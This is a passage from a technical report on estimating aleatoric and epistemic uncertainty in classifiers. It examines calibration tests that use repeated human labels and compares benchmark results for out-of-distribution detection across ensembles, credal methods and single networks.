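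Some of the correlation between AU and EU could come from the data. Ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so models train on fewer of them, and EU should be higher for those images. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the models' AU with the entropy of the labels that several people had given each image. They correlated this entropy with the models' EU, measured as the average divergence of the predictions from a central one. The correlation was at most 0.45 for any method on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the rest of the correlation between the models' AU and EU to the decomposition formulas.

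The correlation of 0.45 is probably too low, because the entropy of a few people's labels is noisy and noise in either of two quantities pulls their correlation towards zero. For almost all methods, even the best-performing uncertainty score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the label entropy, so an EU that reaches 0.45 does about as well as scores chosen to match the human labels. If noise made up two thirds of the variance of the label entropy, the standard correction for noisy measurements would raise the correlation from 0.45 to 0.78. That is a lot of noise, but the study doesn't rule it out.

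A high correlation also doesn't prove that the split is wrong. In the simple case above, EU is AU/n, so if every input has 100 similar training examples, the correct split ranks inputs identically by AU and EU, and the correlation is 1. Mucsányi and colleagues treat low correlation as a necessary condition for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but this holds only if the amount of relevant training data varies enough between inputs. Their result does show that, on familiar images, ranking by EU gives nearly the same order as ranking by AU.

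The paper also reports a test on lightly corrupted images. Corruption should raise epistemic uncertainty more than aleatoric uncertainty and so weaken their correlation, but on ImageNet the correlation fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it rose for the method that had started with the lowest correlation. The paper lists as a limitation that all the networks had finished training on the full dataset, and cites a follow-up by de Jong and colleagues that reduces the training set instead.

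Results from active learning also suggest that current EU estimates add little. In the *probly* benchmark, using TU to choose which examples to label consistently worked better than using EU on tabular data, and at least as well on CIFAR-10. If EU isolated the uncertainty that new labels can reduce, choosing by EU should have worked better. Hofman and colleagues caution that the problem may lie in the estimates rather than the principle.

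Retraining can expose a bad split, but passing this test doesn't confirm that a split is accurate, because both terms might move in the right direction and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Two labels for the same input

A second, independent label makes it possible to measure the size of each term. Take all the inputs for which the model makes the same prediction, and let T_k now be the true probability of class k for an input drawn from this group. It varies within the group if the inputs differ in ways that the model has missed. Two labels of one input are both k with probability T_k², so over the whole group

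P(both labels are k) = E[T_k²] and P(one label is k) = E[T_k].

The covariance of the two labels is the first quantity minus the square of the second:

Cov(label 1 is k, label 2 is k) = E[T_k²] − E[T_k]² = Var(T_k).

Suppose each input in a group has two labels, half of all the labels are "yes", and both labels are "yes" for 41% of the inputs. The variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which equals the four models' EU for input B. If the models had all output 0.5, as on input A, their predictions would have implied that both labels are "yes" for only 25% of the inputs, and the test would reject their split.

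The same pairs give AU, which for a yes/no label is half the share of pairs that disagree. Here 18% disagree, so AU is 0.09. The standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.02 with 100 pairs and about 0.006 with 1,000. One pair for one input gives almost no information, so the builder has to pool inputs, and the result applies to the pooled group.

The labels must be independent once the input is fixed. Suppose every scan in the group is ambiguous, but the second doctor sees the first doctor's verdict and copies it on 64% of the scans. Both labels are then "yes" with probability 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.41, and the test gives an EU of 0.16 even though the true value is 0. The second annotator should therefore work without seeing the first label.

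Some outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome, for which nobody can collect a second label. They argue that this limit comes from the task, not their method, because single labels can't distinguish the two cases in the cast example.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues turn this idea into a general standard. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among the inputs that receive a given Q, the true class probabilities are distributed exactly as Q. For example, if Q puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1, then half of the inputs that receive it should have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. AU then equals the average true noise in the group, and EU equals the actual spread of the true probabilities. This holds for variance and for entropy, without any assumption about the data or how the builder obtained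 Q. Because the comparison is with real labels, an error that all the models share also counts as miscalibration.

Under this definition, EU measures the differences between inputs that the model fails to separate. A model that gives every input the same Q, equal to the distribution of true probabilities over the whole dataset, is perfectly higher-order calibrated but useless, because it separates no inputs. The builder therefore has to check accuracy as well.

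A correct AU is not enough on its own either. If the labels contain no noise and the model is always certain of the wrong class, its AU is correctly zero, but all its predictions are wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues use this case to show that correct values of a symmetric measure such as entropy don't guarantee calibration.

Nobody observes the true probabilities, so the practical version of the standard uses k labels per input. For each group of inputs, the model must predict how often each combination of k labels occurs. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. For yes/no labels, the frequencies of these combinations determine the group's averages of T, T² and so on up to Tᵏ. The variance split needs only the averages of T and T², so two labels per input are enough.

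More labels reveal more of the shape of Q. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model that passes the test with k labels can differ from full higher-order calibration by at most K/(2√k), where K is the number of classes. The difference is the average distance between predicted and true probabilities when they are paired as closely as possible, and it can't exceed 2. With 50 labels, the bound is 0.14 for two classes and 0.71 for ten, which is a weak guarantee for ten classes.

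Estimating entropy takes more labels per input than estimating variance does. On a group of inputs like B, the true average entropy is 0.469 bits. Two labels have an entropy of 1 bit if they differ and 0 if they agree, so entropies computed directly from pairs average only 0.18 bits. With five labels the average is 0.32 bits, and with fifty it is 0.45. A builder who has only pairs should test the variance split.

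The formal guarantee for pairs also requires far more data than the test needs. To estimate the AU of a yes/no label to within 0.025 with 95% probability, the theorem requires about 74,000 pairs in each group, but about 400 are enough if we count the pairs that disagree. The theorem requires so many because its proof first bounds the error in the whole distribution of pairs.

In their main experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which adds at least 50 human labels to each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary network and sorted the images into 100 groups by the network's most probable class and its probability. On half of the images, they recorded which combinations of k labels occurred in each group, and they used these records as Q for the other images in the group. The table gives the average gap between each method's AU and the average entropy of the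 human labels in the group.

| Source of Q | Error in AU |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 |
| Two labels per image | 0.307 |
| Five labels per image | 0.158 |
| Ten labels per image | 0.088 |
| Fifty labels per image | 0.026 |

The network's accuracy stayed at 91% because the procedure changes only Q. FER+ is a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion shown. On this set, the error fell from 0.349 with two labels per photograph to 0.041 with ten. With four labels, training a network to predict the label combinations directly gave an error of 0.355, compared with 0.139 for the grouping procedure.

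The poor result for two labels doesn't contradict the theory, because the experiment measures aleatoric uncertainty (AU) by entropy, which two labels underestimate. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because the error is the distance from the group average. An ensemble that correctly gave a blurred image more AU than a sharp one in the same group would be penalized. Finally, the errors can't be on the same scale as the average human-label entropy, which the paper puts at 0.17. Apart from sampling error, an estimate from two labels lies between zero and the truth, so its average error couldn't be 0.307 on that scale, and the errors can safely be compared only with each other.

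Coarse groups can also make EU include differences that the network's predictions already reflect. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on two images, and gives the remaining 0.4 to "dog" on one and "truck" on the other. Both images fall into the same group and receive the same Q, so their EU includes the difference between them.

### A test that leaves out the spread

*Can we trust our models?* proposes a standard called epistemic calibration, which needs only one label per input. With yes/no labels, the share of "yes" among inputs that receive the same Q must equal the mean of Q. The paper also gives an equivalent condition on the variance, that the average squared distance between the probabilities in Q and the observed share must equal the variance of Q.

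The restatement makes the test look stronger than it is. Let f be the observed share and m the mean of Q. The average squared distance is

(f − m)² + Var(T),

where T is a draw from Q. Setting this equal to Var(T) leaves only f = m. The reported variance cancels, whatever its size. In the cast example, a Q with all its weight on 0.5 passes, and so does a Q with half its weight on 0 and half on 1, whether or not the scans are ambiguous. With two labels per scan, higher-order calibration would reject the wrong one. The claim that epistemic calibration checks whether the reported EU is faithful therefore goes too far.

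Still, the test catches some errors that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose the models' average prediction is 0.9 on each of 1,000 inputs. The models agree on 800 inputs, where 95% of the labels are "yes", and disagree on the other 200, where 70% of the labels are "yes". Overall, 900 labels are "yes", so the classifier looks calibrated. Grouping the inputs by the whole of Q shows that the average prediction is too low where the models agree and much too high where they disagree. A builder can correct both errors without collecting new labels.

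The paper's experiments turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes/no tasks, one for each class. Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off weights instead of units, both did well. Random forests did worst among the methods for which the test was designed. On a simple artificial dataset, the random forest's error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. By the algebra above, these scores mainly reflect errors in the mean. They also depend on how finely one groups the inputs, because averaging each model's outputs over a wide group cancels some of the disagreement between models.

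### Distributions of human labels

With dozens of labels for each input, a builder can test individual inputs instead of groups, using the entropy of the human labels as the reference for AU. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with this reference for almost all methods. They tried up to fourteen ways of turning each Q into a score and kept the best, which was not always the AU from the split. The highest possible correlation is unknown, but it is below 1 because many images have tied label entropies.

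The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, was the exception. It was uncorrelated with the human labels, and its correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest using a separate score for each kind of uncertainty instead of splitting one Q. The Mahalanobis score also detected corrupted images best, but probably because its builders had tuned it on the same corruptions.

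Hofman and colleagues test credal sets, which are predictions in the form of sets of probability distributions, by checking whether each set contains the distribution of human labels for its input. On CIFAR-10H, the methods with higher coverage, meaning their sets contained this distribution more often, also produced larger sets. Coverage is meaningful only together with set size, since a set of all possible distributions always contains the human one.

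They also examined conformal prediction, a procedure that outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%, on average over inputs. On one image dataset, MiceBone, four versions of the procedure met this guarantee, with coverage of about 90%. But the labels in the set accounted for at least 90% of the human votes on only 74% to 79% of the images. On a synthetic dataset the share was 61% to 64%. Neither evaluation tests how TU divides into AU and EU, but the conformal results show that a guarantee that holds on average can fail on many individual inputs. The group averages in higher-order calibration have the same weakness.

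Hofman and colleagues call disagreement among annotators a reasonable proxy for AU and treat the annotators as part of the process that generates the data. This is sound if the model has to predict what annotators will say, but less sound if it has to predict a fact. For example, annotators who know no Swahili would split over the meaning of "kichwa", so a model that correctly gave "head" a probability of 0.98 would appear to understate AU. Doctors can also agree on a scan and all be wrong, in which case their votes show no uncertainty.

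The reference labels may also come from a different process than the training labels. A network trained on CIFAR-10 learns from one label per image, while the votes in CIFAR-10H come from a later relabelling of the test images. The network can learn only the noise in its training labels, which may not match the disagreement among the later annotators. Ahdritz and colleagues found images that divided the annotators for no obvious reason, including one of a cat held by a person.

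Entropy estimated from only a few votes is also too low on average. If people are evenly split between two labels for an image, the true entropy is 1 bit, but estimates from ten votes average only 0.92 bits. FER+ has ten votes per image, so its reference understates the noise. A model built from ten labels per image has the same shortfall, so its error looks smaller than it is.

### Inputs from another source

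These tests apply only to the kind of data the builder ran them on. Their results may not hold elsewhere, even if no single input is unusual. Suppose a model gives the Q of input B to a group of scans, and at the hospital that supplied the test data, half of them have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. The model passes the two-label test. At another hospital, 90% of such scans have a true probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, so the true mean is 0.82 and the variance is 0.058. The model still gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, which are both wrong there, although its AU of 0.09 is still correct.

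A good test result can be misleading for inputs unlike the training data. All four models score the plant photograph at 0.99, so it is grouped with the clear pneumonia scans and seems as trustworthy as they are. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to detect such inputs. Even for milder changes, the results differ between datasets. As Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images more heavily, the uncertainty scores of nearly all methods remained about as good at identifying the network's errors, but on CIFAR-10 the scores became worse at this as the network's accuracy fell.

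A builder who moves a system to another hospital should therefore collect new pairs of labels there. A few hundred pairs in each large group would show how the mix of scans has changed, but not how the model will handle kinds of input that haven't arrived yet.

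## How well epistemic uncertainty detects out-of-distribution inputs

A deployed system will eventually receive inputs of a kind that nobody has labelled, and practitioners hope that epistemic uncertainty (EU) will flag them. Total uncertainty (TU) is a less natural score for this purpose because it is also high for familiar inputs with noisy labels. The table adds two inputs to A and B from the start of the report, with uncertainty measured as variance.

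| Input | Outputs of the four models | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Familiar but ambiguous (A) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar (B) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

EU ranks both unfamiliar inputs above both familiar ones, so its AUROC is 1. TU ties B with A and ranks the last input below A. With the tie counted as half, TU orders 2.5 of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.625. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise warn that the entropy of the averaged prediction can be actively misleading as an OOD score.

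The argument assumes that the estimated EU is low for familiar but ambiguous inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues found that estimates of EU and aleatoric uncertainty (AU) were highly correlated, which casts doubt on this assumption. The advantage of EU over TU may therefore be much smaller in practice than in the table.

### The test procedure

The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues follows the usual procedure:

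1. Train the system and set aside test images from the same source as the training data.
2. Choose a second set of images from another source.
3. Resize and otherwise prepare both sets in the same way. If the preparation differs, the score may separate the sets by image quality instead of content.
4. Draw equal numbers of images from the two sets.
5. Compute the EU of every image, without using any labels.
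6. Compute the AUROC, then repeat everything with retrained models and report the average and the spread.

Equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are convenient but not essential, since the AUROC compares pairs of images and its expected value doesn't depend on the ratio. The spread over retrained models doesn't include the error from the choice of test images. With about 5,900 images of each kind and an AUROC near 0.8, the standard error from that choice is roughly 0.004 for a single method. Differences between methods are somewhat more reliable, because all the methods are tested on the same images.

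The choice of the second set matters most. Researchers call OOD data "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it doesn't. For ImageNet, the near sets in the benchmark are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from classes easily confused with the training classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images individually checked to exclude any that belong to ImageNet classes. The far sets are iNaturalist, with photographs of plants and animals, and Textures, with close-ups of surfaces.

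The labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" are a poor guide to difficulty. A deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, which are both near-OOD sets, compared with 0.815 on iNaturalist and 0.825 on Textures, which are far-OOD. NINCO was the easiest of the four sets for seven of the eight methods with per-set results. A low near-OOD average on ImageNet therefore mostly reflects SSB-hard.

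Tests also differ in whether they use images of new classes or altered images of the training classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. An altered image still has a correct label among the training classes, but the alteration may destroy the detail needed to identify it. Some of the added uncertainty is then aleatoric, because even a perfect model would be unsure. Altered images are therefore a less clean test of EU than images of new classes.

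Some methods need examples of out-of-distribution data for training or tuning. If these examples come from the same source as the test set, the result is weak evidence that the method can detect other unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it. This avoids tuning directly on the test sets, but the original developers may have used some of the same popular datasets.

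### Far OOD images

The main results come from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. The table also gives results for the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the near set is CIFAR-100 and the far figure is an average over four other datasets. All values are AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| Method | Networks | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
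|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 1 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 1 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 1 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
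| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 10 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |

On the far ImageNet sets, the deep ensemble misranks 18% of the pairs, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. The two credal methods do slightly better than the ensemble. The differences from the ordinary network are much larger than the spread between runs, which is at most 0.003 for all four methods.

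The benchmark may understate how well a deep ensemble can perform on ImageNet. The ten networks in its ensemble all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training, whereas the members of a standard ensemble start from different random weights. Using variance instead of mutual information as the uncertainty measure lowers the same ensemble's far average to 0.791.

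The evidential and posterior networks are among the worst methods, and the posterior network is close to chance. The benchmark measured their EU as the number of classes divided by the Dirichlet's precision, so these results concern the quantity that labels can't determine. The posterior network may also have been handicapped on ImageNet because its density model used only 16 features to separate 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, where it used six features for ten classes, it came much closer to the other methods. Neither network beat the ordinary network on either dataset.

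Sharing most of the network can also remove the disagreement between ensemble members that helps detect out-of-distribution inputs. An ensemble of ten last layers trained on one shared set of features had an AUROC on far out-of-distribution inputs of 0.733 for ImageNet and 0.498 for CIFAR-10, the latter no better than guessing. The layers probably learned nearly the same function.

### Near OOD images

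The deep ensemble's advantage almost disappears on the near ImageNet sets, where its AUROC is 0.783 against 0.777 for the ordinary network. A single network with temperature scaling does better than the ensemble, at 0.788. The credal methods keep a modest lead, at 0.800 and 0.806. DDU, which was ahead of the ordinary network on the far sets, scores almost 0.1 below it.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the deep ensemble gains 0.029 over the ordinary network on the near set, more than the 0.016 it gains on the far sets, and DDU does nearly as well as the ensemble. The networks in this ensemble did start from different random weights, which may explain part of the contrast. But the number of classes and the image size also differ, so the benchmark results don't establish the cause.

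The near-out-of-distribution result on ImageNet is more worrying for people who build classifiers, because an X-ray classifier is more likely to receive a scan of a disease that isn't among its classes than a photograph of a plant. If an AUROC of about 0.8 is typical of such cases, then in about one in five pairs of a familiar scan and a scan of an unlisted disease, the detector will rank the familiar scan as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

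### Altered images

The 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary ImageNet images and images from ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the same photographs. The corrupted images were at severity level two, which reduced accuracy by 27%.

The Mahalanobis feature-distance score did best, but it was the only method tuned on these corruptions at this severity. At severity level three, its lead disappeared, even though more heavily corrupted images should be easier to detect. The lead therefore seems to have come from the tuning rather than from feature distance being generally better at detecting unfamiliar images.

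DDU's result supports this reading. DDU also fits a density to the network's features, after training the network in a way meant to keep dissimilar inputs apart, but it had no such tuning and came last, with an AUROC of 0.675.

Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen scores. For methods that supply a second-order distribution, the best score was often not a measure of disagreement between the models. The best of these methods was an ensemble with shared features and several output layers, a design close to the one that failed in the *probly* benchmark. With the scores from the entropy split instead of its best score, it performed only about as well as an ordinary network.

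This is evidence against using mutual information by default, but it doesn't show that another score would work better in practice. Corrupted images probably have higher aleatoric uncertainty as well as higher epistemic uncertainty, which favours scores that respond to both. Choosing the best of fourteen scores also requires out-of-distribution examples similar to those the model will receive after deployment, and developers rarely have these beforehand.

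### Credal predictors

The credal wrapper in the table uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble, with no additional training. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. The credal set consists of all predictions within these ranges, and EU is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. The gain over the deep ensemble, between 0.008 and 0.024 in the four columns, comes entirely from summarising the networks' outputs differently.

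This summary gives much more weight than mutual information does to a single network that disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine networks give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives 0.5. Mutual information is 0.15 bits, but the entropies in the credal set range from 0.08 to 1 bit, so EU is 0.92 bits. This sensitivity was a reason for caution earlier, but it seems to help more than it harms in these tests, perhaps because one uncertain network is often the first sign of an unfamiliar image.

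Training ten networks takes too much computation for many large models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) builds the credal set from one trained network. The method adds a constant t to the network's raw score for one class, on every training example, and finds how far t can move in each direction before the likelihood of the training labels drops below a fraction α of its original value. The two limits give the lowest and highest plausible probability of that class for any new input. The paper reports an AUROC slightly below that of credal methods that use several networks, with almost no extra computation.

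However, the limits on t are the same for every input. A probability p becomes

p·eᵗ / (1 − p + p·eᵗ),

so the range depends only on p and the class. If t can move by 0.5 either way, a probability of 0.5 gets a range from 0.38 to 0.62, and a probability of 0.99 gets a range from 0.984 to 0.994. The resulting EU is a function of the network's ordinary class probabilities and contains no further information about the input. The method is thus a way of rescoring a first-order prediction, despite its credal form.

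Its results also depend heavily on α. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.616 in the *probly* benchmark, which set α to 0.5, and 0.859 in a later comparison, which set α to 0.95. The AUROC of each of the four other credal methods in both comparisons changed by at most 0.005, so the choice of α most likely explains the difference. Even 0.859 is below the ordinary network's 0.872 in the *probly* benchmark.

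The later comparison comes from Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, who propose a predictor called CreWare. It compares the features of a new input with those of every training example. Each example counts as a fraction between 0 and 1 of an observation, depending on how similar it is. The fractions add up to the evidence e, and the class shares among them give a local estimate p̂. The credal set contains every prediction p with

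KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α)/e,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose α is 0.95 and the local estimate is 0.5. With evidence of 100, the set runs from 0.48 to 0.52. With evidence of 0.1, it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. A familiar but ambiguous input therefore gets a narrow set and an unfamiliar one gets a wide set, as the argument for EU requires.

| OOD data, CIFAR-10 training data | CreWare | Credal wrapper | Decalibration |
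|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.859 |
| TinyImageNet (near) | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.857 |
| SVHN (far) | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.911 |
| Places365 (far) | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.871 |

CreWare has the highest AUROC on all four datasets and uses one network instead of ten. In another experiment, on images of blood cells, its credal sets grew substantially as corruption made the classifier less accurate, while the other credal methods' sets barely grew.

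These results probably come from the comparison with the training data, which CreWare shares with DDU and the Mahalanobis score. Löhr and colleagues compare CreWare only with other credal methods in this table, so the table doesn't show whether the credal set adds anything to a plain feature distance. The *probly* figure for DDU on CIFAR-100, 0.899, suggests some improvement, but DDU also did well on CIFAR-10 before failing on the near ImageNet sets. CreWare needs to be tested on those sets too. Löhr and colleagues list the quality of its features as a limitation they want to examine.

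### Detectors without a second-order distribution

A detector doesn't need Q. Gillis and Trappenberg list several that work on one trained classifier. The simplest uses the highest class probability, and others use the energy score (computed from the raw class scores), the gap between the top raw score and the rest, or a distance in feature space. Among single-classifier methods, the *probly* benchmark includes the ordinary network, temperature scaling and DDU, but not the energy score or the highest raw score, and it reports no OOD result for the Mahalanobis score. The benchmark therefore can't show that second-order methods beat current detectors in general.

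On the far ImageNet sets, temperature scaling alone gives a gain of 0.024, more than half of the ensemble's gain of 0.041. It divides the raw class scores by one number T, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This leaves each input's most probable class the same but can change which of two inputs has the higher entropy. Suppose there are three classes, and the raw scores are (2, 2, −10) for one input and (3, 0.5, 0.5) for another. With T = 1, the first input has the higher entropy, 1 bit against 0.73. With T = 3, the second does, 1.46 bits against 1.07.

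Ensembles compare less favourably when computation is taken into account. On ImageNet, one network took about 3 GPU hours to train and an ensemble took about 25. The ensemble also needs ten passes per prediction.

Among methods that train only one network, the Laplace approximation matches the deep ensemble on ImageNet, at 0.785 on the near sets and 0.821 on the far sets. This is better than one would expect from Gillis and Trappenberg's low rating of the method, but on CIFAR-10 it falls below the ordinary network. DDU matches the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but fails on the near ImageNet sets. Temperature scaling is the only single-network method in the table that beats the ordinary network in all four columns, though by just 0.002 in one. Monte Carlo dropout used 100 passes per prediction without improving detection.

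The benchmark doesn't include a single network trained with the ensemble's 25-hour budget, so we can't tell from it whether training ten networks is the best use of that time. It may not be, since Gillis and Trappenberg cite work in which strong pretrained features dramatically improved such detectors, particularly on near-OOD data. A builder with one budget for everything should therefore try a better pretrained network with temperature scaling before training ten copies of a weaker one. If the ten networks already exist, the credal wrapper's score is worth computing alongside mutual information.

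### What a higher AUROC shows about EU

A higher AUROC means that the score more often ranks an image from one particular OOD set above a familiar image. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every EU by 100 leaves it unchanged, although the share of the variance reported as epistemic would then be wrong by a factor of up to 100. A split can therefore give a good AUROC and still fail every test in the previous section.

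A score can also have a good AUROC without measuring doubt about the correct first-order prediction. DDU's score measures how unusual the features are, and Löhr and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this is different from what EU measures.

The *probly* results don't show that methods that detect OOD inputs well also choose useful images to label, as we would expect if OOD detection measured the general quality of EU. The credal relative likelihood method had one of the highest near AUROCs on CIFAR-10, at 0.917. Using its EU to choose images to label gave an average accuracy over all rounds of 81.3%, no better than the 81.5% of an ordinary network that chose the images where its top two classes were closest. The variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) had a near AUROC of only 0.812, well below the ordinary network, but reached an average accuracy of 82.4%. These accuracies also depend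 on how well each method predicts, so they don't test EU alone. Still, a builder who wants to use EU to choose images to label should test it on that task, because the method with the highest AUROC may not be the best at it.

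## Out-of-distribution inputs that epistemic uncertainty misses

Even the best detectors in these benchmarks misranked many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better uncertainty estimates won't remove such errors. OOD detection is meant to determine where an input came from, but a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label applies to it.

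By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are p_out(x)/p_in(x) times the prior odds, where p_in is the density of ordinary inputs and p_out is the density of inputs from the other source. Mutual information includes neither density, because it is computed only from the class probabilities that the models in Q output at x. If a hospital's stray inputs come from a new scanner instead of someone's holiday photographs, p_out changes, which changes whether many inputs should be classified as OOD, but each input's epistemic uncertainty (EU) stays the same.

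A perfect model of the ordinary inputs would not be enough either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary and OOD inputs are both normally distributed with variance 1, but ordinary inputs have mean 0 and OOD inputs have mean 2. Flagging the inputs with the lowest density under the ordinary distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging the largest values gives 0.92, the best possible. But if the OOD inputs had mean −2, the same rule would give 0.08. The best rule depends on the distribution of OOD inputs, which the builder usually doesn't know.

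Epistemic uncertainty can therefore detect out-of-distribution inputs only because models tend to disagree about inputs unlike their training data. But models can also agree about such inputs, or disagree about inputs that resemble their training data.

### Familiar images with several valid labels

ImageNet gives each image one label, although many images show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with more than one valid label and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000 training classes. Measures computed from a network's logits (its raw class scores), such as the highest class probability, separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

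This is a failure of total uncertainty (TU). Epistemic uncertainty (EU) should in principle fix it, because EU is zero wherever the models agree, as on input A. The comparison used scores from single networks, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble's mutual information would have done better. Estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are highly correlated on ImageNet, which is a reason to doubt that it would have.

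### Unfamiliar inputs with a confident label

A model can confidently misclassify out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently classified many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Similarly, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, every logit-based score did about as well as chance at detecting the "striped" images in the Textures dataset as out-of-distribution.

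They also measured FPR@95 for 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, using three OOD datasets. On average, the networks accepted 66.5% of OOD images with the highest class probability as the score, and more than 60% with each of three other logit-based scores. A score with no information would accept 95%. The rates varied widely by network and dataset. With the highest raw class score, a ResNet-50 accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD, while the largest network, pretrained on far more data, accepted 45% of it and 34% of Textures.

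The paper's language example is a model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The text gives FPR@95 values above 0.95 for the SNLI dataset and above 0.92 for QNLI, but the table gives 0.95 to 0.96 for SNLI and only 0.83 to 0.88 for QNLI. The SNLI result is no better than chance, but it may be harmless. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs mainly in that its sentences come from image captions, so the model may answer many of these inputs correctly. QNLI is more worrying because it involves a different task, judging whether a sentence answers a question.

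EU would help with the dogs only if models that separate cars from trucks equally well disagreed about them, and nothing in the training data makes them disagree. If every good car-truck boundary puts dogs on the truck side, even exact Bayesian inference gives an EU near zero, which is correct as far as the labels "car" and "truck" are concerned. These single-network results don't show how often this happens. Hofman and colleagues report that the ensemble clearly outperforms one network on far-OOD images, which suggests that useful disagreement is common.

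### What the last-layer experiment measured

Li and colleagues also claim that epistemic uncertainty gets worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as in-distribution data accumulate. With unlimited data, they argue, the posterior collapses to a single model, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input, including out-of-distribution ones.

To illustrate this, they trained a new last layer on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They applied a Laplace approximation to this layer, following *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection worsened, approaching that of a single network.

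However, the score they describe plotting is the maximum softmax probability, the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. One minus this number is TU under zero-one loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate EU. Its result also follows from a formula in Kristiadi and colleagues. For a yes/no label, let a be the mean of the raw score and v its variance under the posterior. The confidence is then approximately

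σ(|a| / √(1 + πv/8)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a raw score into a probability. As v shrinks, the confidence returns to σ(|a|), the value for a single network.

Mutual information could have behaved differently, so it needs a separate check. Suppose the raw score is wx, where the posterior for the weight w has mean 1. Ordinary inputs are near x = 1, and an unfamiliar input is at x = 10. A hundred times as much data reduces the variance of w from 1 to about 0.01.

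| Variance of w | Input | Highest averaged probability | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 1 | x = 10 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | x = 1 | 0.73 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | x = 10 | 0.9998 | 0.00005 |

The averaged probability ranks the unfamiliar input as safer in both cases. Mutual information ranks it correctly when there is little data but incorrectly when there is a lot. When v is small, mutual information is roughly proportional to v·p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. At x = 10, v is 100 times larger than at x = 1, but p(1 − p) is more than 4,000 times smaller.

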